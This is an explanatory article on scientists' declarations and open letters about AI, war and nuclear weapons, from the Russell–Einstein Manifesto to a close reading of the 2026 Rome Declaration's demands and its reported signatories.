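# Scientists' Declarations and Open Letters on AI and International Peace

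## What these declarations are and the terms they use

Scientists' declarations and open letters on artificial intelligence (AI) and peace are public texts in which researchers, often together with Nobel laureates, company staff or religious leaders, ask governments and companies to keep AI from making war more likely or more deadly. A declaration is a statement that the participants of a meeting adopt. An open letter is a text that its authors publish, usually for particular decision-makers, and that other people also sign. Neither binds any state, so these texts can have an effect only if people who read them act.

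The best-known early letter on AI dates from July 2015, when AI and robotics researchers asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. Later texts addressed the most powerful general-purpose AI models, and then nuclear weapons. The fullest recent text is the Rome Declaration, formally the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Nobel laureates, AI researchers, nuclear experts and religious leaders adopted it that July on a papal estate outside Rome. It ends with "remember your humanity, and forget the rest", a line from the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the 1955 warning about the hydrogen bomb that people who write such texts still take as their model.

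### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and radioactive ash fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project during the war, worked out from the fallout that the bomb had three stages (fission, fusion, then fission again) and that this design produced exceptionally heavy fallout. Rotblat (2001) recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that he shared the finding with the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell described his fears in a BBC radio talk on 23 December 1954. More than six million people heard it, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*.

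In a February 1955 letter quoted by the History News Network, Russell told Albert Einstein that "eminent men of science ought to do something dramatic". Einstein agreed and asked Russell to write the draft. Russell reworked his radio talk, keeping its ending almost word for word. Einstein signed on 11 April and died a week later. Einstein's letter of consent was waiting for Russell in Paris on the day he heard of the death.

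Russell had sent Einstein a list of 15 other people he hoped would sign. Five of them did, and the final text had 11 names. By Rotblat's account, Russell cared more about balancing left and right than about Nobel prizes. But only one signer came from a communist country, Leopold Infeld of Poland, and only one of the Western laureates was a declared communist, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. No Soviet scientist signed, though Russell had one on his list. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* notes that some of those who declined were sceptical or hostile.

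Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) bases its argument on fallout rather than blast. The signers wrote that a hydrogen bomb could destroy London or Moscow, but that the world might recover from such losses in a few centuries. They feared the radioactive dust more because it could spread much further than people had supposed, and a war with many such bombs might end the human race. They added that no expert called the worst outcome certain, but none could rule it out.

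A less familiar passage of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto calls illusory the hope, shared by many, of prohibiting the bomb while leaving war otherwise as it was. Once war broke out, it argues, both sides would start making hydrogen bombs whatever they had promised, because a side that held back would lose to a side that did not. The manifesto therefore calls for an end to war itself. It still welcomes an agreement to give up nuclear weapons as a first step, because any deal between East and West would lower tension, and because each side would worry less about surprise attack if it believed the other had carried out the deal sincerely. It does not explain how either side could come to believe that. The same wartime objection applies to calls today for a ban on a military use of AI. The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons offers little in reply beyond the precedent of earlier weapons treaties,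 such as those on chemical and biological weapons.

The formal request was modest compared with the argument. The signers urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes by peaceful means. A public statement would have satisfied the first request. Two signers attached reservations, which show the limits of the group's agreement. Joliot-Curie wanted to add "as a means of settling differences between States" to the phrase about renouncing war, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller would accept a nuclear agreement only alongside a balanced reduction of all armaments.

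Russell read the text to a press conference in London on 9 July 1955. It opened with a call for scientists to meet, and within days Cyrus Eaton, an Ohio industrialist, offered to pay for a meeting at his house in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The organisers had planned to meet in New Delhi instead, but Russell called that off because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. In July 1957, 22 scientists met at Pugwash. They came from 10 countries, including neutral ones and ones on both sides of the Cold War. They discussed the hazards of nuclear energy, its international control and the responsibility of scientists, and agreed to set up a permanent organisation, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs.

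Pugwash (1955) describes the Manifesto as leading "directly" to this conference. In Rotblat's account, however, he and Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had begun planning a meeting with Soviet scientists soon after Stalin died in 1953. By 1955 they had an agenda, which the 1957 conference used. The Manifesto probably contributed publicity, famous names and a donor more than the idea.

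Rotblat and Rabinowitch then asked American and British scientists which kind of meeting they wanted. Only a few favoured large gatherings that issue public resolutions. Most preferred smaller meetings, either to clarify scientists' own thinking or to influence governments on immediate political problems. Pugwash accordingly met mostly in private, with participants who represented only themselves. Although it grew out of the most famous declaration of this kind, it did most of its work without declarations. It did not give them up, however. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists it as an organising partner of the assembly that produced the Rome Declaration.

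According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (2024), 18 Nobel laureates issued a parallel text, the Mainau Declaration, on 15 July 1955; the German scientists Otto Hahn and Max Born had drafted it, and 52 laureates supported it within a year. Its signers told all nations that they must renounce force as a final resort or "cease to exist", as translated in the Max Planck Society's *Science's appeal against war*.

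### Who is speaking, and to whom

An assembly's declaration is a text that people agree on after meeting for some days. It is usually addressed to governments, and sometimes also to companies and the public. Examples include the Rome Declaration and the declaration of the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), which about 20 laureates and about 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago to prepare. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes another, the consensus statement that Chinese and Western AI scientists signed in London in April 2026. A meeting's adoption of a declaration is weak evidence of what any one participant thinks of a particular clause, unless someone has attached a reservation, as Muller did.

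A few people write a researchers' open letter, and everyone else can only accept or reject the whole text. The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), names no addressee, but according to Communications of the ACM (2015), its organisers meant it for the United Nations talks on such weapons. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has hosted many of these letters, and its *FLI Open Letters* includes the 2023 call for a pause in training the largest AI models. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* describes a more recent example, the October 2025 appeal against superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass people at nearly all mental work. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* covers an October 2026 letter from 463 AI experts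 about AI systems able to carry out cyberattacks.

In a pledge, by contrast, the signers promise something about their own conduct. In the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge of 2018, they promised not to take part in developing such weapons. Readers can check this kind of promise against what the signers later do, which is rarely possible with an appeal to "the international community".

An employees' letter goes from staff to the company that employs them. The signers risk their jobs but have some leverage, since the company needs their labour. In 2018, Google employees asked their chief executive to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Employees of AI companies also wrote *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, but they addressed their request to the US government and asked nothing of their employers (Fortune, 2026).

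### The terms

Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds a nuclear launch. Satellites and radars detect a possible missile, staff judge whether the signal is real, a leader hears the assessment and decides, and a communications network carries the order to the crews. AI could be used at any of these points. A request to keep AI out of "nuclear systems" is therefore hard to assess until one knows which point it covers.

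An autonomous weapon, once activated, uses sensor data to select and engage (attack) targets without further human input. The 2015 open letter gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet preset criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

States have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Their main forum for discussing them is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe how its members argued over single words in 2025. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description. Most states wanted it out, partly because they feared it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people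 or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore preferred to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, but most others thought that adding "identify" might narrow the talks too far. The wording determines which weapons a future treaty would cover.

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions while a person formally makes the decision. One example is a program that lists buildings for an officer to approve as targets. A ban on autonomous weapons would normally not cover such a program, even if the officer approves the targets very quickly.

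That officer is the reason people speak of meaningful human control, which means control by a person who understands the system, can challenge its output, and has the time and authority to reject it. The 2015 letter and the Rome Declaration both rely on the phrase, but neither defines it. According to Bruun and colleagues, some governments hold that the law of war already requires meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, while others hold that the human involvement required depends on the context of use. A compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", gained support in 2025, although the United States denied that existing law requires it.

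Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so what counts as frontier changes as models improve. The 2023 pause letter instead used a fixed threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4, which many models have since passed.

Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The cycle can be automated to different degrees. For example, it is partly automated when engineers choose the experiments but let a model write code for its successor. The Rome Declaration's demand on recursive self-improvement concerns only the "fully-automated" form.

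Three diplomatic terms recur as well. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of military exercises, lowers the chance that one state misreads another and can help even where verification is not feasible.

### The main texts, 2015 to 2026

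| Date | Authors | Addressee | Central request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | AI and robotics researchers | UN talks on autonomous weapons | Ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Future of Life Institute |
| August 2017 | AI and robotics companies | The CCW | Heed the danger that their technology ends up in autonomous weapons | Future of Life Institute |
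| 2018 | Signers of the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge | Chiefly the signers themselves | Never delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine | Future of Life Institute |
| March 2023 | AI researchers and others | All AI laboratories | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Future of Life Institute |
| February 2024 | The Elders (a group of former leaders), the Future of Life Institute and others | World leaders | Address climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI | Future of Life Institute |
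| July 2025 | Nobel laureates and nuclear experts, Chicago | World leaders | Reduce the threat of nuclear war | Nobel Laureate Assembly |
| October 2025 | Computer scientists and other public figures | None named | Halt the development of superintelligence | Digital Watch |
| April 2026 | Chinese and Western AI scientists, London | States | Cooperate against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse | Tsinghua AIR |
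| July 2026 | Nobel laureates, AI researchers, nuclear experts and religious leaders, Rome | Governments, AI developers and international bodies | Restrain both the AI and the nuclear arms race | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | US government | Support international work on tools to pace automated AI development | Fortune |
| October 2026 | 463 AI experts from 34 countries | AI organisations and governments | Keep AI models capable of cyberattacks off outside networks by default; create an international body on containment | dpa-AFX |

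### Questions to put to any such text

The order matters somewhat, because readers need to know what a text's signers are asking for before they can judge whether those signers are the right people to ask for it.

1. What exactly does it ask, of whom, and could an outsider tell whether they had done it?
2. Who signed, what do they know about this particular subject, and who is missing?
3. Do the arguments hold? A claim that AI makes nuclear war more likely, for example, needs a mechanism and some evidence, and a famous name supplies neither.
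4. Could states or companies carry out the measures, and could they check on each other?
5. How have security specialists and AI researchers answered, including those who share the worry but reject the remedy?
6. Did anything change afterwards, and would it have changed anyway?

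## Reading what a declaration asks for: the Rome Declaration of 2026

Reports of a declaration often overstate what it contains, so a reader who wants to know what the signers asked for has to read it sentence by sentence. The Rome Declaration is good practice because it covers nuclear weapons, frontier AI, cyberattacks and education in roughly a thousand words, and some of its demands are much firmer than others.

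### How the text arose

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a doctors' organisation, started the project with the laureates' assembly that had issued a declaration in Chicago a year earlier. The Vatican hosted the meeting. IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) says the place was chosen because the Catholic Church favours abolishing nuclear weapons and Pope Leo XIV had recently called for guardrails on AI. Catholic World News' *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) reports that a dozen institutions helped to organise the meeting, along with the Domus Communis Foundation, whose president is the retired Vatican diplomat Cardinal Silvano Tomasi.

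The Pope had made his call in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter on Church teaching) dated 15 May 2026. Presenting it on 25 May, he compared AI with the industrial upheaval that an earlier Pope Leo had addressed in *Rerum Novarum*, and said that AI is "dramatically changing how war is waged" (Holy See Press Office, 2026). The encyclical says that AI "now demands to be 'disarmed'", as quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land. Kimball (2026) told the assembly, in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, that the encyclical also calls the belief that security requires nuclear deterrence "widespread yet erroneous". Both ideas reappear in the declaration, whose first principle is headed "Disarming the Next Arms Race" and whose preamble rejects the belief that fear can provide lasting security.

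The encyclical probably gave an existing project its occasion and much of its vocabulary, so Free Times' *Vatican Hosts Global Summit of Nobel Laureates, AI Experts and Former Leaders* (2026) probably overstates its role in describing the meeting as "born from" it. Only seven weeks passed between the Pope's presentation of the encyclical and the opening of an assembly with more than 200 participants. The link to the Vatican also predated the encyclical, since Cardinal Tomasi had spoken at the Chicago group's public event in July 2025, as the University of Chicago (2025) reported.

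The participants spent 14 and 15 July at Borgo Laudato si', in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, and moved to Rome's city hall on the Capitoline Hill on 16 July for the signing. They heard expert panels and worked on the text behind closed doors. ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026) describes one working group, on "A New Architecture of Global Responsibility", which discussed AI regulation, world institutions and the prospect of talks between the United States, Russia and China. The final text names none of those three countries. The sentence about "an equally dangerous AI race" was already in the organisers' preparatory materials, according to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

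The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) circulates in two slightly different versions, both of which state that the participants adopted them. In the version posted by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the last demand is for nuclear nations to adopt policies that "strengthen strategic stability" and "progressively reduce" the likelihood of first use. Strategic stability means, roughly, that no nuclear-armed state could gain by striking first. The copies on the websites of The Elders and British Pugwash lack both that phrase and the word "progressively". The British Pugwash copy also links to a page where members of the public can sign. Some drafters may have wanted "strategic stability" left out because it comes from deterrence theory. The AI demands are the same in both versions apart from one heading and the word order of one sentence.

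### Diagnosis, principle and demand

It helps to sort a declaration's sentences into diagnoses, principles and demands before judging any of them. A diagnosis describes the world and can be wrong, a principle is a claim about what is right or acceptable, and a demand is a request for somebody to do something. A demand can be unwise even if the diagnosis behind it is true, and people who share a principle can disagree about every step that might follow from it.

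The preamble to the Rome Declaration mostly describes problems. It says, for example, that "AI built into nuclear systems leaves little time for, or even replaces, human judgement". Because this claim is in the present tense, it needs evidence about existing systems. The preamble also predicts mass job loss from AI, but a reader could doubt that prediction and still accept nearly all of the declaration's requests.

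"We reject the belief that lasting security can be built on fear" is a principle that a government could endorse without moving any missiles. The Rome Declaration calls all six of its numbered parts "principles", but most of the sentences in them are demands.

A declaration's verbs are an unreliable guide to what it asks for. In the Rome Declaration, "We must prevent the malicious use of artificial intelligence in cyber operations" sounds like a firm commitment, but it was written by laureates, researchers and clergy, who do not run any cyber forces. The declaration also uses "We support" to endorse the UN's scientific panel on AI, which may help the panel but does not request any specific action.

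Five questions help in reading each real demand: who has to act, what do they have to do, at what threshold does the demand apply, how would anyone check, and by when? One demand in the Chicago declaration does well on all five. The declaration calls on Russia and the United States to start negotiating "immediately" on a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear arsenals, and to keep to New START's central limits in the meantime. Those limits are published figures, and anyone could follow the result. New START expired in 2026, and no arms control treaty has replaced it.

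Here are the demands in the Rome Declaration, with the same questions applied to each.

| Principle | Action | Addressee | Threshold | Means of checking | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disarming the next arms race | Share AI's benefits, promote helpful uses, restrain the most destabilising ones | Governments, frontier AI developers, researchers, "the international community" | "Most destabilizing", with no definition | None | "Now" |
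| 2. Responsible development | Publish the principles that guide models' behaviour; bear liability if models depart from them | AI developers (and, by implication, lawmakers) | None | Publication is visible to all; nothing on adherence | None |
| 2. | Develop and monitor AI in line with humanity's interests, international law and human rights | None named | None | Monitoring, with no monitor named | None |
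| 2. | Neither start nor permit fully automated recursive self-improvement without means to monitor and halt it | Organisations and governments | Full automation without such means | None | None |
| 3. Responsible use | Never let an automated system make the final launch decision | None named; nuclear-armed states by implication | "Final decision" | None | None |
| 3. | Adopt a treaty against reckless integration of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems | None named; states by implication | "Reckless", with no definition | None | None |
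| 3. | Prevent malicious use of AI in cyber operations and in attacks on critical nuclear infrastructure | "We" | "Malicious" | None | None |
| 3. | Carry out fail-safe reviews of nuclear forces | Nuclear states | None | None; no duty to publish | None |
| 4. Responsible governance | Enable a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI | Governments, corporations, international organisations | No pace given | "Verification" and evaluations, without detail | None |
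| 4. | Expand research and dialogue on global governance of AI | None named | None | None | None |
| 5. Responsible leadership | Educate and involve young people; create a digital commons of data on existential threats | None named | None | None | None |
| 6. Nuclear disarmament | Negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons | None named; nuclear-armed states by implication | Zero weapons | Elimination to be "verifiable" | One that the negotiators would agree |
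| 6. | Reject nuclear weapons as permanent instruments of security; strengthen the norms of the two main nuclear treaties | "The international community" | None | None | None |
| 6. | Stop arms racing and the growth of arsenals; resume negotiations; meet legal obligations | Nuclear-armed states | Any expansion | None | None |
| 6. | Lower alert levels, extend decision time, move away from launch on warning, strengthen crisis communications, prevent cyber operations against nuclear command | States | A direction, no figures | Restraints and reductions to be "verifiable" | None |
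| 6. | Adopt doctrines that make first use less likely | Nuclear nations | A direction, no figures | None | None |

(Launch on warning means firing when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. A fail-safe review is a state's examination of its own safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use.)

None of the AI demands has a deadline. "Now" in the first principle expresses urgency but doesn't specify a date. Only the demand for complete nuclear disarmament mentions a time limit, which the Rome Declaration leaves to the negotiators. Dates would have been hard to agree on in three days among so mixed a group, and a missed date can make a whole campaign look like a failure. But without dates, it will be difficult to show in 2028 or 2030 that any government or company has fallen behind.

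The demand that developers publish the principles behind their models is the easiest to check. A state can carry out a fail-safe review without any other state's consent, which makes that demand the easiest to start on. But the Rome Declaration does not ask states to disclose that they have done one, so outsiders might never know.

### What the wording permits

The Elders' copy reads "An automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon." Of the steps that lead to a launch, this sentence covers only the leader's choice. It would allow AI to identify the attack, estimate the chance of a false alarm, list possible responses and rank one first. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, warned the assembly that leaders with little time could receive a menu of counterstrikes devised by algorithms.

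The sentence is also unclear about orders given in advance. Suppose a leader authorises a computer to retaliate if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. One could say the leader made the final decision when giving the order, or the computer made it when it detected that the conditions had been met.

Twenty specialists discussed the problem at a one-day meeting in Rome on 13 July, just before the assembly opened. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) is a record of their views rather than a consensus. According to the record, a person who approves a recommendation at the end of the process may have only "nominal" control if software has chosen what information that person sees and how the options are framed. But it also lists the ban on AI making the final decision among the core norms that states could agree on early, before they have solved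 verification. That seems a fair defence of the sentence as a minimum, since a narrow rule is easier to agree on than a broad one.

Several nuclear-armed states, however, have already made similar statements, sometimes stronger ones, which Kimball collected. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Russia said that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" covers the analysis a leader receives, which the Rome sentence does not address. But the three governments' promise is loose, since a human can be "involved" while software performs most of the task. Governments can also withdraw such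 statements. The United States included similar language in a 2023 draft declaration on military AI, but the current version no longer contains it. Repeating the norm may therefore have some value, even if it adds little that is new.

The proposed treaty would prohibit only "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. No government is likely to describe its own programme as reckless. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission, a statement Kimball also quoted.

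People in the coalition drew different conclusions from this. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs the board of IPPNW, said that integration was well under way and could not be reversed, so states must eliminate nuclear weapons. A treaty on reckless integration makes sense only if states can manage AI in nuclear systems while the weapons still exist. The declaration includes both demands, and a reader may support one without the other.

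The best clue to what "reckless" might mean is the treaty demand's stated purpose, which is to maintain meaningful human control. A program might combine satellite and radar data and give officers a probability that an attack is under way. A government would call this careful use, because an officer reads the number and a leader decides. A critic would call it reckless if the officer had no independent source and only two minutes to act. The declaration cannot settle that dispute, because it does not define meaningful human control. The drafters almost certainly knew this, since Pugwash describes the definition as a recurrent theme of the assembly. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a minimum that negotiators could use. Decision-makers would have to know when an assessment came from AI, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to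 reject it. By that standard, the critic would be right to call the two-minute case reckless.

*Recursive self-improvement.* The Rome Declaration says that no organisation should start, and no government should permit, fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor it and, if needed, halt it. A company that automated the whole process but kept a monitoring team and a way to shut the system down would not breach this clause. The declaration does not specify who should hold those means, how well they must work, or who decides that a halt is needed, so a developer could judge for itself whether it complies.

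The clause is one of the firmer AI demands in the text, though it is not a ban. It applies to governments as well as developers, and it describes a recognisable activity. The threshold may also be near. Within two weeks, AI company staff and leaders published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and Clarke quotes their warning that they "could be close to automating AI research".

*Liability and slowdown.* Two other demands are weaker than they appear. The Rome Declaration says developers should be liable for their models' adherence to the principles they publish themselves, so a developer with modest principles would have modest liability. Its next sentence adds that AI should serve humanity's interests and respect international law and human rights, but makes nobody responsible for this. It also asks governments and companies to "enable" a coordinated slowdown. On a strict reading, they could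 do this by building the mechanisms for verification and evaluation without ever slowing down.

### Autonomous weapons are in the title only

The published declaration is titled *Humanity at the Threshold* and its title refers only to AI and nuclear weapons. Vatican reports gave it a much longer title. *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*, an Independent Catholic News article that reprints a Vatican report, calls it a declaration for an "Unarmed and Disarming Peace" in an age of AI, "Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons", "New Digital Protocols" and "Emerging Models of Digital Development".

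The body of neither version mentions autonomous weapons. The closest phrase is "restraint in its most destabilizing applications" in the first principle, which could cover autonomous weapons or many other things. Digital protocols are also missing, and the closest passage to a model of digital development is one sentence about a digital commons.

Speakers at the meeting did discuss autonomous weapons, according to Pugwash, and Kimball asked for binding rules on human oversight of them. The encyclical also covers them, and PPC Land reports its warning that such weapons make war more "feasible" and less subject to human control. The reason the final text omits them is not public. The long title may simply describe the agenda. Free Times printed nearly the same title in an article dated 13 July, the day before the meeting opened, but this is weak evidence because the article describes the meeting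 in the past tense.

Some accounts treat the text as covering what its title suggests. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) says that the signers called for stronger international cooperation on autonomous weapons. At the signing, Cardinal Baldo Reina said the declaration was a clear reminder that no machine or algorithm can be "at the center" of decisions on which humanity's survival depends. That would rule out much of the decision support that the declaration's "final decision" sentence allows. He also said that decisions about life and death must stay under meaningful human control, which would cover armed drones as well as nuclear missiles. Campaigners can quote the cardinal on these points, but they cannot cite the declaration in support of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

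### The Chicago declaration of 2025

The physics laureates David Gross and Brian Schmidt proposed the Chicago assembly after the Mainau Declaration of 2024. It met at the University of Chicago on 14–16 July 2025, ending on the 80th anniversary of the first atomic bomb test. The resulting text is mainly about nuclear weapons and is less critical of deterrence than the Rome Declaration. Its signers accepted that fear of nuclear war had helped to preserve "some stability among nations", but called permanent dependence on it a reckless gamble.

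One paragraph of the Nobel Laureate Assembly text deals with AI. It calls on all states to discuss the scientific, legal and military implications of AI and other emerging technologies. Because AI is fallible, nuclear-armed states should ensure "meaningful and enhanced" human control over nuclear command and control, and allow more time to judge whether incoming information is reliable and whether using force is wise. Because people are fallible too, those states should adopt a "two-person rule" requiring at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force.

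The European Leadership Network's commentary finds the Chicago proposals on human control and decision time more specific than those in the Rome Declaration, and the texts support this. The Rome Declaration also calls for longer decision time, but it does so in a list of nuclear measures and doesn't say what the time is for. The Chicago text states the purpose, which suggests a way to test a state's procedure by whether it leaves enough time to check a warning against another source. The Chicago two-person rule is even more exact, because a launch procedure either requires a second person or does not, and it would force a change wherever one leader can order a launch alone. The Rome Declaration has no equivalent rule, but it adds the treaty, the fail-safe reviews and the demands on AI developers, while the Chicago text asks nothing of AI companies.

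Sources disagree about how many recommendations the Chicago declaration makes. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) gives "nine actionable recommendations", the University of Chicago's report gives "13 calls to action", and the assembly's own website gives 14. The text supports all three counts. It has nine paragraphs of recommendations after the introduction. These contain 14 sentences in which the signers "call on" somebody, 13 addressed to states and one to scientists, academics, civil society and communities of faith. Another sentence says that all nuclear weapons states "must" enter discussions, which would make 15, and counting each action separately gives about 24. For most purposes 14 is the best figure, because it follows the signers' own wording and includes the call to groups other than states.

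The university's report also says that participants called for AI-assisted monitoring of possible nuclear tests. The declaration does not mention such monitoring, although participants may well have discussed it.

The same count gives a rough measure of how directly the Rome Declaration addresses anyone. Seven of its sentences are built on "we call". Three of them name who should act (governments and AI developers, governments and corporations, and nuclear-armed states). The other four call for a treaty, more research, a digital commons and disarmament negotiations without saying who should provide them.

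## Checking who signed and what the signatures show

A count such as "200 signers" is hard to interpret on its own. The first check is whether those people signed the text or only attended the meeting, and the second is whether the count includes organisations. Later checks cover the signers' expertise, employers, interests and countries, and how the organisers verified each name. After the first check alone, a reader can be fairly sure of only a little over a dozen of the Rome Declaration's reported 200 signers.

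### Who attended and who signed

No published copy of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly text names the participants who adopted it, and there seems to be no full public list of signers.

Journalists described support for the declaration differently. Angelus News reported that more than 200 people signed. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* said the same 200 "affirmed" the text, and Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, wrote that participants "endorsed" it. The most specific account is a photo caption in Diaz-Maurin's *AI for peace* (2026), which says "over a dozen" laureates signed on 16 July. The photograph shows one page with several signatures beside a page of print. That fits a dozen or so names much better than 200, though there may have been other pages.

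The Chicago meeting of 2025 shows why one shouldn't infer signatures from attendance. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts attended, but according to UChicago News the group that issued the declaration on the last day included 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts. So about a third of each group had apparently not signed by then. Some may have left early, needed an employer's permission, or disagreed with the text.

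It is safe to say that more than 200 people took part in a meeting that adopted the Rome declaration, and that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed it. The Elders named two of these laureates: Juan Manuel Santos, the former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese surgeon.

If the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons* page later collects 50,000 signatures, that will be evidence of public interest, but it will be evidence of expert opinion only if the organisers count experts separately.

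### Laureates and laureate organisations

Free Times and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) both report that 30 Nobel laureates attended the Rome meeting. Aleteia's figure of 30 covers "Nobel Laureates and Nobel-laureate organizations", and IPS Noticias' *De la era nuclear a la era de la IA* (2026) also counts representatives of organisations among its "some 30". The count that includes organisations is probably right, because several of the meeting's organisers have won the peace prize, including IPPNW in 1985 and Pugwash in 1995.

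Someone who represents a prize-winning organisation can be mistaken for a laureate. On the website of the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, the entry for the physicist Karen Hallberg reads "Secretary General, Pugwash, Nobel Peace Prize '95". Pugwash shared that prize with Joseph Rotblat, and Hallberg has not won one. She can speak for a prize-winning organisation but should not be counted as a laureate. IPPNW wrote that "more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, diplomats" and others gathered in Rome, and a hurried reader could take this to mean 200 laureates.

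The figure of 30 was also published before the meeting. The Diocese of Hallam's *World leaders, Nobel laureates, AI experts to gather at Borgo Laudato si’* announced that 30 laureates, representatives from 30 countries, 20 AI experts and 30 universities and research institutions would take part. After the event, Aleteia reported 30 laureates, 20 AI leaders and 30 institutions. Reporters probably copied these round numbers from the organisers, and it isn't clear that anyone counted the attendees.

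The Chicago organisers kept better records. Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025) reports that 129 laureates, 39 of them in physics, and 44 nuclear experts had signed by September 2025. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026) still gave the number of laureates as 129 on 1 July 2026. Only about 20 laureates went to Chicago, so more than 100 of the 129 must have signed a finished text that they had not debated at the meeting. The number of nuclear experts rose by only four. To find out what nuclear specialists thought of the Chicago proposals, a reader can look at those 44 names and mostly ignore the 129 laureates.

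The Mainau Declaration of 2024 also gained signatures over time. Thirty laureates signed it on 5 July, and 104 had signed by 25 September. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings published their names.

| Count | Reported by | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome: more than 200 participants | Clarke | The size of the meeting | How many signed |
| Rome: 30 laureates and laureate organisations | Aleteia | That the guest list was distinguished | How many were individual laureates |
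| Rome: over a dozen laureates signing | Diaz-Maurin | Personal support for the final text | Whether any specialists also signed |
| Rome: 20 AI leaders | Aleteia | That people from AI companies attended | Their own views, and their employers' |
| Chicago: 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts at the launch | UChicago News | Support from people at the meeting | Why others there had not signed |
| Chicago: 129 laureates and 44 nuclear experts | Physics Today | Wide support among laureates | What AI researchers think |

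### Expertise, employers and missing countries

The Rome Declaration makes claims about AI and nuclear weapons, so expertise in either is relevant. Clarke reports that the laureates at the meeting had won prizes in peace, medicine, economics and physics, and that nuclear specialists came from more than 30 institutions, so both kinds of specialist attended. But the signatures that reporters confirmed are those of laureates, and the two whom The Elders named are a politician and a surgeon. Santos, the politician, won his prize for negotiating an end to a civil war, and that experience is relevant because several of the declaration's demands depend on negotiation.

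Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended, but their presence doesn't commit their employers to the coordinated slowdown the declaration requests. Pugwash distinguishes "AI industry representatives" from "AI workers concerned with the current development of AI", so some of these people may have come as critics of their own industry. A slowdown could cost a leading company revenue but also protect its lead over smaller rivals. An employee's signature is better evidence of real worry when the request would probably cost the employer money than when the employer would gain.

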